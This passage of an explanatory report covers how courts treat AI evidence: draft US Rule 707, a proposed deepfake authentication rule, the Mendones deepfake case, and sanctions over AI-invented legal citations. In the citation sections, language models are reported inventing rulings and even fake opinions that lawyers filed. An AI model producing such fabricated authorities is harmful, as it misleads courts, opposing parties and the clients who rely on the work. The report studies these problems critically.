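The committee thinks a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, because the proponent will not have shown that the method is reliable. It compares such a system to an expert who relies on experience and must explain how that experience led to their conclusion. But it allows the proponent to overcome this problem with an expert who describes how the system learned and with studies that show a low error rate.

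How judges apply this exception would largely decide what Rule 707 does. Nobody can fully explain how most large neural networks reach a particular answer. If judges normally excluded evidence for that reason, they would keep out much of the evidence that modern AI produces. If they readily accepted a low error rate in place of an explanation, evidence from a well-tested system would usually get in. The second approach seems more sensible for tasks with known right answers, such as matching photographs of the same person. It works badly where nobody can check the answers, because the error rate can't be measured.

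### Two pictures and a similarity score

The committee's 2026 example is a machine-learning program that determines how similar two works of art are. Suppose a painter sues a poster company for copying her picture of a harbour. Her assistant uploads both images to a program that scores similarity from 0 to 1, and it returns 0.91. The painter offers this result as evidence through the assistant's testimony.

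**Requirement (1) is that the evidence will help the trier of fact.** Jurors can compare the two pictures themselves, so a score alone may not help them. It may also measure the wrong kind of similarity. Copyright protects how an artist expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and two paintings of harbours at sunset will share boats, water and an orange sky whether or not one was copied from the other. The score would be more helpful if it gave jurors information they couldn't get from looking at the pictures, such as how rarely two independent paintings of harbours are so alike.

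**Requirement (2) is sufficient facts or data.** The painter would need to show that the program received good images of both works and had been trained on enough art of this kind. If its training pictures were mostly product photographs from online shops, it may have learned to match objects and ignore brushwork.

**Requirement (3): reliable principles and methods.** The measured error rate depends heavily on which pictures are tested. Suppose the developer scored 10,000 random pairs of unrelated pictures and 50 got 0.9 or more, a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. Lawsuits are usually about pictures that look alike, so a fairer test would use pairs in the same style and of the same subject by artists who had never seen each other's work. If 30 of 200 such pairs scored at least 0.9, the relevant false alarm rate would be 15 per cent, thirty times the developer's figure.

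**Requirement (4) is a reliable application to the facts.** A sound program can still give a misleading result if someone uses it carelessly. The assistant might have cropped the poster to show only the most similar part, or photographed the painting under yellow light. The poster company could rerun the program on the complete images. If the score fell to 0.6, the judge would have good reason to doubt that the assistant applied the method properly.

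The assistant can describe the upload, but she can't address most of these points, so the painter would ordinarily have to provide an expert. In exceptional circumstances, independent tests on similar paintings might be enough, but the redraft allows proof without an expert only for requirements (2) to (4).

If the judge admits the score, the painter might still present it to the jury without calling the expert. The company would then have nobody to cross-examine about the program. It could call its own expert or show the jury the program's inconsistent results, much as a lawyer confronts a human witness with her earlier statements. The committee recognises that this may be harder than attacking an expert's testimony, and suggests that judges tell jurors that machines make mistakes and not to trust output merely because a machine produced it.

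### Premature, redundant or too permissive

The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Its main objection is that the problem hasn't yet appeared in court. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the May meeting that trial judges can already require an expert or more information under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

Its 13-page comment letter was harsher. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the letter predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". It also included a full-page diagram to show that the rule would "serve little purpose", because existing rules already apply. These two claims are compatible if the harm comes from lawyers arguing about what the rule covers rather than from the rule's own terms.

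The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, also calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). It would be redundant if every judge demanded the same proof for machine-generated evidence that Rule 702 requires of an expert. Judges can already demand that proof, but Roth argues that nothing clearly requires them to. The result may depend on which judge hears the case and whether the opposing lawyer thinks to object.

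Many other commenters told the committee that the problem already exists because parties are presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Furman names the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association among them. The federal defender Nicole Owens made the same point in May, also without giving a count of cases.

The evidence for a widespread problem is therefore thin, but waiting for more reported cases may not show whether one exists. A defendant who pleads guilty after seeing a computer match never gets a ruling on whether the match was admissible. A lawyer who doesn't know that Rule 702 might apply won't raise it, so no opinion will discuss it. A survey of prosecutors and defence lawyers would probably reveal more than another search of published opinions.

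A different complaint is that the rule would let in more bad evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supports keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries, but it argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the published text would encourage such evidence. Because the 2025 version was written specifically for machine evidence without an expert, it could suggest to lawyers that leaving out the expert is a normal choice.

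In its new note, the committee denies any such intention, and under the redraft an expert is ordinarily necessary. That answers much of the objection about the judge but less of the objection about the jury, which may still see the output without hearing from the expert who vouched for it. Civil litigants have no constitutional right to confront witnesses, but in a criminal trial the defendant's right to do so might force prosecutors to call someone to testify, at least if a company prepared the output for the prosecution.

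### Costs and scope

The American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who mostly sue on behalf of injured people, worried that the rule was too broad. The association argued that courts might have to apply the stricter test to evidence they now admit routinely, such as location data and surveillance footage, according to the National Law Review.

Surveillance footage is a weak example, because Rule 707 would apply only to evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A shop assistant does not need to be an expert to testify that she saw a man take a coat, so the rule would not cover a plain recording of the theft. Location data is a stronger example, because a phone or network often has to calculate a position from radio signals, and a witness who explained that calculation might well need to be an expert.

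The National Law Review also reports a more serious objection, that parties would need expensive technical experts, which would favour those with the most money. The painter in the example might pay more for an expert than her picture is worth. But without the rule, the score could come in unexamined, and the poster company would then have to pay an expert to show what was wrong with it. The choice is partly about which side should pay first, and evidence law usually puts that burden on whoever offers the evidence.

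A party may also be unable to get the necessary information at any price. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that many of the most capable tools are proprietary, and that a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require error rates, details of training data and validation studies. A developer that sells mostly to businesses for use outside court has little reason to release this information for one customer's lawsuit. Courts would then lose some accurate evidence. Developers whose customers often go to court would be the most likely to cooperate, so the rule might gradually improve forensic tools but do little for general ones.

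Other commenters wanted to separate the rule from Rule 702 altogether. One witness argued in written testimony for the 15 January hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) that judges shouldn't have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into terms for models and algorithms. A test written for AI evidence could refer directly to training data and error rates.

The committee kept the link because experts use AI too. With separate tests, the judge might have to apply one set of requirements to the painter's similarity score and another to an expert who relied on it. Using the same requirements for both also means a party gains nothing by leaving the expert out. The note's list of factors gives some of the technical guidance these commenters wanted, although a note doesn't bind judges as the rule's text would.

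### Where AI ends and ordinary software begins

Once the committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", the rule's scope depended on the definition of AI. The broad 2020 definition covers systems that make predictions. Taken literally, it could include a spreadsheet that projects a shop's lost profits or a crash-reconstruction program built from ordinary physics equations, although neither was trained on data.

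The note refers to another part of the 2020 statute to narrow the definition. That part describes AI systems as perceiving their surroundings, turning those perceptions into models through automated analysis and using the models to produce options. This description fits a facial recognition program better than a spreadsheet, but a judge would have to find it in the note, and many programs fit only some parts of it. Shapiro added that the Justice Department defines AI differently, and that much of the technology now common in court combines AI with other software.

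Owens and Roth suggested looking at what a program does in the case, and both used Cellebrite, a tool for examining phones, as an example. If it only copies the messages on a phone, it may not need an expert to explain it. If it analyses those messages to identify the owner's most important contacts, the result is an opinion about what the data mean, and a judge should test it. Because the same product can do both jobs, a court can't tell from its name or technology whether Rule 707 should apply.

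Roth had earlier proposed that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360. Her wording avoids the need to define AI. It would treat a secret formula written by a person like a neural network if a jury can't check the conclusions of either, which makes sense because either can be wrong. But it would also cover much old and uncontroversial software, so judges would need another way to exempt calculations that nobody seriously doubts.

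The redraft's exemption for judicial notice may be too narrow. The text exempts facts that a judge may notice because nobody can reasonably dispute them, such as the distance between two towns on Google Maps. The note describes a broader exemption, for AI processes whose reliability is open to judicial notice. Suppose the delivery company offers satellite data to show that its van was a mile from the shop. A judge might accept that satellite positioning generally works, but the parties dispute where the van was that morning. The company would qualify for the exemption in the note but not for the one in the text.

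A party may also use AI without realising it. A routine update might switch an accountant's software from a fixed formula to a learned model without making it look any different. The accountant's client would then have no reason to give notice, and the opponent no reason to demand a hearing. The rule depends on the proponent knowing and admitting that the evidence came from AI. If the proponent instead presents a fabricated recording as genuine, the dispute is about authenticity, which the committee has addressed in draft Rule 901(c).

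The experts who met the committee in Boston on 15 October did not resolve the problem. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panel on Rule 707 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". The distinction is hard to draw because programs that once used only fixed rules now often include some machine learning. If the rule covered only programs that learn from data, it would leave out badly written conventional programs. Without that limit, it could require a hearing even for a spreadsheet.

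Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the committee's work on AI. He cited concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

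## Deepfakes and proof that a recording is genuine

Draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party presents as such, but a deepfake is presented as an ordinary recording, so someone first has to suspect that it is fake. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California state court, the judge suspected the plaintiffs' videos herself because the fakes were poorly made.

### The videos in Mendones

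In March 2025 the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial when no important fact is really in dispute. They supported the request with videos, photos and screenshots of messages. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists nine exhibits that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected someone had altered or created with generative AI.

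Some of the exhibits seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas. The judge wrote that the speaker was monotone and robotic, chose odd words and did not pause where a person would, according to the order quoted in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. In an extract from the order published by EDRM, an electronic-evidence group, the judge also noted a lack of facial expression and a looping picture. The judge could compare these exhibits with another that appeared to show the real Haas. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) adds that one video had a person in colour against a black-and-white background, and that the typeface and spacing of some iPhone messages looked wrong.

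At a hearing on 12 June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said some of the people in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to show why she should not end the case. They had to answer questions and hand over the metadata, the information a device stores in a file about when and how the file was made. The judge also ordered the person who took the images and the people in them to appear in court, according to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*.

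The metadata of one Haas video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running version 12.5.5 of Apple's operating system. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that Apple's AI features arrived only with version 18 and needed an iPhone 15 Pro. She rejected Mendones's attempt to blame Haas for the video. The mismatch alone proves only that Apple's own AI features did not produce the video on that phone. Someone could have made it with other software, and anyone can edit metadata. But the judge also had the strange footage and the missing witnesses, and she could check all three without a laboratory.

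On 9 September 2025 the judge found that the plaintiffs had knowingly submitted at least two AI-made exhibits. She dismissed their case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claim again. She thought a fine would be too light and a referral to prosecutors too severe, according to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference?*. Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she refused to reconsider in early November.

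The judge doubted many other exhibits but lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them. Ending the case made this unnecessary, but it also meant that the plaintiffs lost any sound claim they may have had apart from the fakes.

The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* attributes the discovery of the fake to the obsolete technology used to make it. The judge's questions about the phone and the witnesses could also have exposed a much better fake, but the judge would have had no reason to ask them if Haas had looked natural on screen.

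### A witness who sincerely recognises a fake

Under Rule 901's low standard, anyone who knows a speaker's voice can authenticate a recording of it. That made sense when a good imitation required a skilled mimic. Software can now clone a voice from a sample and generate any words in it. The better the clone, the more confidently an honest witness will identify it as the speaker's voice, so her confidence is no longer much help in telling the two apart. Cross-examination does not help much either, because she is neither lying nor hesitating.

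Only 8 per cent of people in a test realised that an AI agent was calling them, according to Doppel, a company that sells protection against AI impersonation (CBS News, *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, 2026). Doppel profits from fear of AI impersonation, and jurors who know that the parties dispute a recording would listen more carefully than someone answering the phone. But a witness who vouches for a voicemail may have decided whose voice it was when she first played it and had no reason to suspect a fake.

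A witness who was present at the event can compare the recording with what she remembers, as well as recognise a voice or a face. But even she may miss a small change. The neighbour who watched the van hit the shopfront, for example, could honestly confirm a video in which only one character of the number plate is false.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had worked on deepfakes at six meetings by May 2026. It has drafted a Rule 901(c) but has neither approved it nor published it for comment. Under the draft, a party claiming that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. If it did, the party offering the item would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic before the judge could admit it.

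In the summary introducing the draft, Furman writes that "the opponent must prove authenticity" at the second step. This must be a slip, because the rule's text and the committee's note both put the burden on the proponent, and a party that calls a recording fake would have no reason to prove it authentic.

Because of the first step, parties don't have to prove a video genuine every time somebody says "deepfake". The note justifies the second step on the grounds that anyone can now make a deepfake with little effort or expense, and that jurors find deepfakes harder to detect. Once the opponent has met its burden, the ordinary methods of authentication in Rule 901(b) are no longer enough by themselves. For example, testimony from a witness with knowledge of the event would not usually be enough.

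The draft also covers items that need no authenticating witness under Rule 902, such as newspapers and certified public records. Jeffrey mentions a warning from another judge, Erica Yew, that forged documents can easily enter official records. A clerk's certificate on a forged deed would confirm that the office holds the deed, but not that the deed is genuine.

An opponent must normally give notice before trial that it will present evidence of fabrication. The judge can excuse late notice, because a party may discover the problem only after the trial has begun.

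### One voicemail through both steps

Suppose the shopkeeper also has a voicemail in which a man who sounds like the delivery company's dispatcher apologises for what "our van" did to her window. A former colleague of the dispatcher identifies the voice as his. Under the present rule, that would normally be enough to authenticate the recording.

Now suppose draft Rule 901(c) is in force. The company's lawyer argues that voice cloning is cheap and that the dispatcher's voice is in the company's advertisements. This shows only that somebody could have made a fake, so the company fails at the first step and the ordinary standard still applies.

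The lawyer returns with more evidence. The dispatcher swears that he never left the message. The company's telephone records list no call to the shop that day, and an audio examiner finds that the background noise repeats every two seconds, as if a program had generated it in a loop. A reasonable jury could conclude from this evidence that the voicemail is fake, so the judge may move to the second step even if she herself puts the chance of fabrication at only 35 per cent.

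The shopkeeper must now persuade the judge that the message is probably real. The colleague's identification does little to show this. A telephone network log showing a forty-second call from the dispatcher's own mobile at the right minute would help a great deal. So would a copy of the message still on the network's voicemail server, because a file found only on the shopkeeper's laptop could have come from anywhere. If the judge is persuaded, she admits the voicemail, and the company can still dispute it in front of the jury. Otherwise, she excludes it.

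The case is harder if the company offers only the dispatcher's sworn denial. A reasonable jury might believe him, which is all the first step literally requires. But if a denial is enough, anyone whose voice appears on a damaging recording could deny it under oath and force the other side to prove it genuine. If judges demand more, someone who really was impersonated but cannot pay an examiner may never get past the first step. Under the note, a "broad claim" of fabrication is not enough, but the note does not settle how much a specific denial is worth.

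The restriction to generative AI causes another problem. If a human mimic left the voicemail, or somebody spliced together real recordings with old editing software, the message would be just as false, but the draft rule would not apply. The company might have strong evidence that the message is fake without knowing how someone made it. The committee is considering whether to extend the draft to all AI, but that still would not cover the mimic. If the rule covered fabrication by any means, the company would not have to prove which tool the forger used.

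Money affects both steps. A forensic expert costs from a few hundred dollars for hourly advice to several thousand for a project, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). Jeffrey reports a warning from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that someone could use a cloned voice to create threatening messages and influence a restraining order. The draft's higher standard would help a person falsely accused this way, but it would hurt a real victim whose abuser swears that her recording is a clone, if she cannot pay to prove that it isn't. State courts hear most such cases. Many of their authentication rules are worded much like the federal one, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, so they could easily copy an amendment.

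### What a detector's answer is worth

A program that reliably detected fakes would make much of this easier. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and 10 per cent of genuine recordings. The chance that a flagged recording is fake depends on how common fakes are among the recordings a court tests. The table compares a court that screens every recording, of which 1 per cent are fake, with one that tests only disputed recordings, of which half are fake.

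| | Screening everything | Testing disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes in 10,000 recordings | 100 | 5,000 |
| Genuine recordings | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Fakes flagged (90%) | 90 | 4,500 |
| Genuine recordings flagged (10%) | 990 | 500 |
| Share of flagged recordings that are fake | 8% | 90% |
| Share of unflagged recordings that are fake | 0.1% | 10% |

When the court screens every recording, about eleven of every twelve flagged recordings are genuine. A flag multiplies the prior odds that a recording is fake, here by nine, just as the likelihood ratio for a DNA match multiplies the prior odds. Nobody knows how common fakes are in court, so a judge can't turn a flag into a probability without other evidence. She can treat it as a reason to ask for the original file and the person who made the recording.

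The detector's error rates may not apply to a recording offered in court either. Researchers usually measure them on fakes from known programs. A forger may use a newer program, or send the file through a messaging app that compresses it and removes the traces a detector looks for. The National Center for State Courts warns that detectors are brittle on real-world fakes. A forger with access to the same detector can also keep changing a recording until it passes.

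Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told Furman's committee in Boston on 15 October 2026 that AI images keep improving and that she does not expect a scientific way to detect them in future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee that people can no longer tell the output of the latest leading models from authentic media, and that such output costs almost nothing to make. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports both statements. Both speakers know the generators well, but their statements are judgements, not results from tests on courtroom evidence.

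If detection fails, courts will have to rely more on provenance, a traceable history of where a file came from and what happened to it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI generator puts in its output so software can recognise it later. According to N+, new laws in California and the European Union require watermarks. A watermark can show that an image came from AI, but a missing watermark is only weak evidence that an image is genuine, because a forger can try to remove it or use a generator that doesn't add one.

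Provenance can also help to prove that a recording is real. A camera can attach a digital signature when it takes a picture, and any later change to the signed file makes the signature invalid. The signature does not show that the scene was real, since someone could have pointed the camera at a screen. Most genuine recordings have no signature, so a missing signature should not count against them. For now, the best provenance evidence is often an ordinary record, such as the telephone network's log of the shopkeeper's voicemail.

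### Fifteen judges out of 931

Furman's committee decided in May 2026 not to propose a deepfake amendment for now, mainly because it found few courts that had faced the problem. A survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts, supported the decision. The center asked district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges whether a party before them had challenged audio or video evidence as a deepfake. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that 931 judges replied, 45 per cent of those asked, and that 15 had faced such a challenge. Two-thirds of those 15 had seen only one in 2024 and 2025, and most of the challenges arose in civil cases. Researchers found four of the cases in the federal courts' online records.

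The argument for waiting rests on doubts about what a stricter rule would achieve, as well as on small numbers. Riana Pfefferkorn, who has written about deepfakes in court since 2020, opposes a higher bar for authentication in a talk described by Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford research group. She thinks it is unclear what a higher bar would stop at present, and notes that lawyers can already challenge a file's provenance, its integrity or the record of who has handled it. If nearly every challenged recording turned out to be genuine, draft Rule 901(c) would mostly add hearings and expense, and would sometimes exclude genuine recordings.

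But the survey counted challenges, so it would have missed any deepfake that went unchallenged. It could also have counted genuine recordings that a party called fake. It would not have included *Mendones*, because that case was in a state court, as most family and housing disputes are. Mondaq suggests that the lack of newer cases may mean that forgers now use better technology and escape notice. That is possible, but there would also be few cases if few people tried to use deepfakes. A better measure would take a random sample of recordings that courts had admitted without dispute and trace each one to the device and person it came from.

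Furman told the October meeting that commentators keep predicting deepfakes in court but that judges have not seen many. Baker Botts reported that the members appeared split afterwards.

The committee's compromise is to perfect the draft now and hold it until courts need it, so that it would be "ready to go without delay". Even then, if a wave of fakes became obvious in the spring of 2028, a rule might not take effect until December 2030, on the timetable Furman gave for Rule 707. Starting early would avoid this delay, but the rule's definition of generative AI might be out of date by the time judges apply it.

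No version of the rule would help much if nobody raises the issue, and draft Rule 901(c) depends on a party to challenge the evidence. In *Mendones* the judge raised the issue herself, but she could do so only because of what she saw on the screen. A self-represented tenant who faces a landlord's convincing fake may have neither the money nor the knowledge to object. Training judges may help more in such cases than a rule. The National Center for State Courts has published short guides for judges, and Jeffrey reports that its checklists cover where an item came from, who had access to it and whether anyone altered it. A judge can ask those questions about an important recording even if it looks perfect.

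### When a party calls a real recording fake

The better known deepfakes are, the easier it is for someone to deny a genuine recording. Scholars call this the "liar's dividend". If a company's dispatcher really did leave a recorded apology, the company could still claim that software had cloned his voice, and hope that one or two jurors no longer trust recordings.

The draft rule's first step blocks the easiest form of this tactic, because an unsupported claim does not force the shopkeeper to prove anything more. According to the committee's note, judges can also use Rule 403 at trial to exclude general evidence about how easy fakery is, and they can control what lawyers argue. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee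 v. City of Troy* (2021), a lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court reversed the judgment his side had won.

These answers restrain lawyers, but jurors who have watched fake videos may distrust a real one even if no lawyer questions it. A careful proponent may therefore have to spend money calling a witness to explain where a recording came from, even if nobody disputes it.

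On the other hand, a suspect recording may prejudice a jury that sees it, a concern Grossman and Grimm (2025) raise in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*. Travis Ridout, who tracks political advertising, told CBS News that a fake image stays in the mind "even if we know it's not real". He was talking about voters, but jurors may be no better at forgetting. That favours having the judge decide before the trial whether to admit the recording, rather than warning the jury after they have seen it.

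A truthful defendant must still be able to object. If a prosecutor plays a recording of a confession the defendant never made, the defendant's own word may be the only evidence that it is fake. Under Rule 104(d), he can testify about admissibility without facing cross-examination on the other issues in the case. But testifying would commit him to an account under oath before the trial, so his lawyer might advise against it.

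Canadian courts have already rejected several such claims. In *R. v. Flett*, the defence wanted the court to exclude Snapchat videos that showed the accused with a handgun unless prosecutors proved them real and unaltered. According to Blakes, the court accepted that the reliability of electronic evidence can be a genuine issue, but found that the defence had only raised the "spectre of AI". The court also relied on testimony that the videos matched how the accused looked at the time of arrest. Such a match is strong evidence if the videos appeared before the arrest, but if they surfaced later, a forger could have copied the accused's appearance from a police photograph.

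The court in *Flett* and the judge in *Mendones* faced opposite problems, but both compared the recording with facts outside it. In November 2026, Blakes described new guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council that covers both fake evidence and false claims that genuine evidence is fake.

### Putting the duty on lawyers

Since 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it to a court, whereas the federal draft applies only after an opponent objects. A lawyer is well placed to check a recording because she can ask her client for the phone that made it and call the person who appears in it before the other side spends anything. The duty also gives her a reason to ask awkward questions that a client might otherwise resent.

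A convincing fake could still get past a diligent lawyer, particularly if her client believes it is genuine. The duty also would not have helped in *Mendones*, where the plaintiffs represented themselves.

Rules of civil procedure normally bind every party, with or without a lawyer. Ontario has been working on new civil rules, with a draft expected in November 2026. The test in the Canada Evidence Act, which governs criminal trials and other federal matters, is about as easy to meet as the one in Rule 901 in the United States. According to Mondaq, a party must present evidence capable of supporting a finding that an electronic document is what it is claimed to be. Sincere testimony from a witness who has mistaken a cloned voice for a real one could meet either test.

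## False citations and AI-written testimony

A careful lawyer may unknowingly offer a court a convincing deepfake, but she has less excuse for a false citation, because she can look up every ruling in her brief. Courts in many countries have found that lawyers, and people representing themselves, skipped that check after using a language model. Witnesses now use the same models to write their statements. This is harder to police, because a court has no record of what a witness remembers to check the statement against.

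### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim, and cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the rulings, the lawyers stood by them and handed over copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

In June 2023 a federal judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge to whom they had attributed a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, notes that the judge punished them for standing by the original mistake as well as for making it.

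### Ayinde v. Haringey

The leading English ruling began when Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man, sought judicial review against a London council, asking a court to check whether it had acted lawfully. His barrister, Sarah Forey, drafted the grounds of his claim on behalf of Haringey Law Centre, which gives free legal help. The grounds cited five fake cases, Regan (2025) recounts in *The insider*. When the council's lawyers could not find the cases, the law centre played down the errors without explaining them.

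In *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), the first judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs, which are expenses caused by lawyers' own misconduct. A more senior court then held a hearing on 23 May 2025 to consider whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025). Contempt of court is interference with justice, and a judge can punish it with prison.

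On 6 June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson ruled in the High Court case *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*. English lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court, knowingly or recklessly, so the judges did not need a new rule about AI. They held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before relying on them. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, as she would with a trainee's work.

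In the second case, that duty extended to research done by the client. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a bank for tens of millions of pounds, and his solicitor filed a statement that cited 45 cases, of which 18 did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself with AI tools, and the solicitor had trusted it, although a client normally relies on his lawyer to know the law.

The judges said the court can publicly criticise a lawyer, order her to pay costs, strike out the case, refer her to her regulator, start contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police. Contempt depends on the lawyer's state of mind. Al-Haroun's solicitor had not known that the citations were false, so the judges only referred him to his regulator.

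Forey's position was worse. She denied having used AI to draft the document and said the cases came from a list she kept. The judges did not accept this, and reasoned that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and was not telling the truth about it. Either met the threshold for contempt. They still decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and it was unclear who had trained and supervised her. They also referred her to her regulator and warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

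Much of the ruling dealt with supervision. Sharp wrote that AI use needs "an appropriate degree of oversight" (quoted in Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents*). She said this must come from heads of chambers, who lead groups of barristers, and managing partners of law firms. In later cases, the court will ask whether they provided it. This is sensible, since a firm can require a second person to check citations, which a trainee working alone probably won't arrange.

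### More than 2,000 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has tracked these decisions in a database since spring 2025. He had found 206 by 10 July 2025, as MPR News (2025) reported, and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. It grew by about five cases a day between May and October 2026.

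Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on material a model invented, and has discussed the use of AI more than in passing. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin has included a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He covers invented arguments and exhibits as well as citations, but does not try to count every false citation or every use of AI in court papers.

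The total is therefore not an error rate, which would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI and how many false citations nobody noticed. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1 per cent contain an invented case. The next year they file a million, and 0.3 per cent do. The number of bad briefs triples, from 1,000 to 3,000, although each brief is much less likely to contain an invented case. Judges may also have become more alert to false citations and more willing to write about them. The figures do show that the warnings since *Mata* have not stopped the problem.

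Specialised legal research tools have not ended the problem either. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that tools which retrieve real legal documents before answering still gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those tools are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### When the ruling is real

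A brief may also cite a real ruling but misquote it or misstate what it decided. As with the Indian tribunal's invented passages, a search for the case name will not reveal the error.

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* because she had not verified an AI-assisted brief and had not been candid about how she produced it. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) adds that asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer can leave errors undetected.

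The same article gives an example of a citation error that probably involved no AI. When the Fifth Circuit announced in 2024 that it would not adopt an AI rule, its notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), on forms for bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on lawyers' discipline. Both rules exist, so checking only that the cited rule existed would not have caught the error.

### General duties or an AI certificate

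Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires anyone who signs a filing to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented case is not existing law, and in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided on 2 October 2026, a Brooklyn judge found that a lawyer had broken the rule by citing one. The lawyer had admitted using AI to find cases and filing them without checking them.

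The judge imposed no penalty, however. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that sanctions under Rule 11 are discretionary and may go no further than needed to deter a repeat. The lawyer had withdrawn the citation, and another judge had already warned him. Courts seem to treat a lawyer's behaviour after an error is discovered as at least as important as the error itself, which gives lawyers a good reason to admit it.

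The general duty can also leave doubt about which lawyers to fine. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach over false authorities in one brief but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. His candour deserved credit, but a local lawyer who signs what others send him is supposed to check it.

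The alternative is a certificate that spells out the checks. Courts have drafted several, and they ask for different things.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the filer certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | In force | The legal arguments have a proper basis, after reasonable inquiry |
| Florida | In force since 15 June 2026 | The authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Texas | Draft, awaiting a final order | The citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
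| Tenth Circuit | In force from 1 January 2027 | A human has checked that the authorities exist, the quotations are accurate and each authority supports the point made |

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for six western and central states, first proposed requiring a certificate only for documents written with generative AI. After public comment, it extended the rule to every filing, with or without AI, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026). Lawyers therefore do not have to work out which of their programs contain a language model, or whether using a grammar checker would trigger the requirement.

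The Tenth Circuit's rule deals more directly than any other in the table with real rulings cited for points they do not support. The Texas draft would cover an invented holding but, as Baker Botts points out, does not address whether a real authority supports the argument. The Tenth Circuit's heavy penalties include treating the affected issue as waived, so a client could lose a good argument because her lawyer was careless.

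A certificate gives people without lawyers a checklist, which the broad language of Rule 11 does not. The benefit for lawyers is less clear. A lawyer who ignores her existing duty when she signs a filing may also ignore the certificate, and nobody yet has evidence that certificates reduce false citations. A requirement to attach the relevant page of each ruling would be harder to meet just by signing. The Mississippi judge Henry Wingate now does something similar with his own drafts.

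### The October meeting on Rule 11

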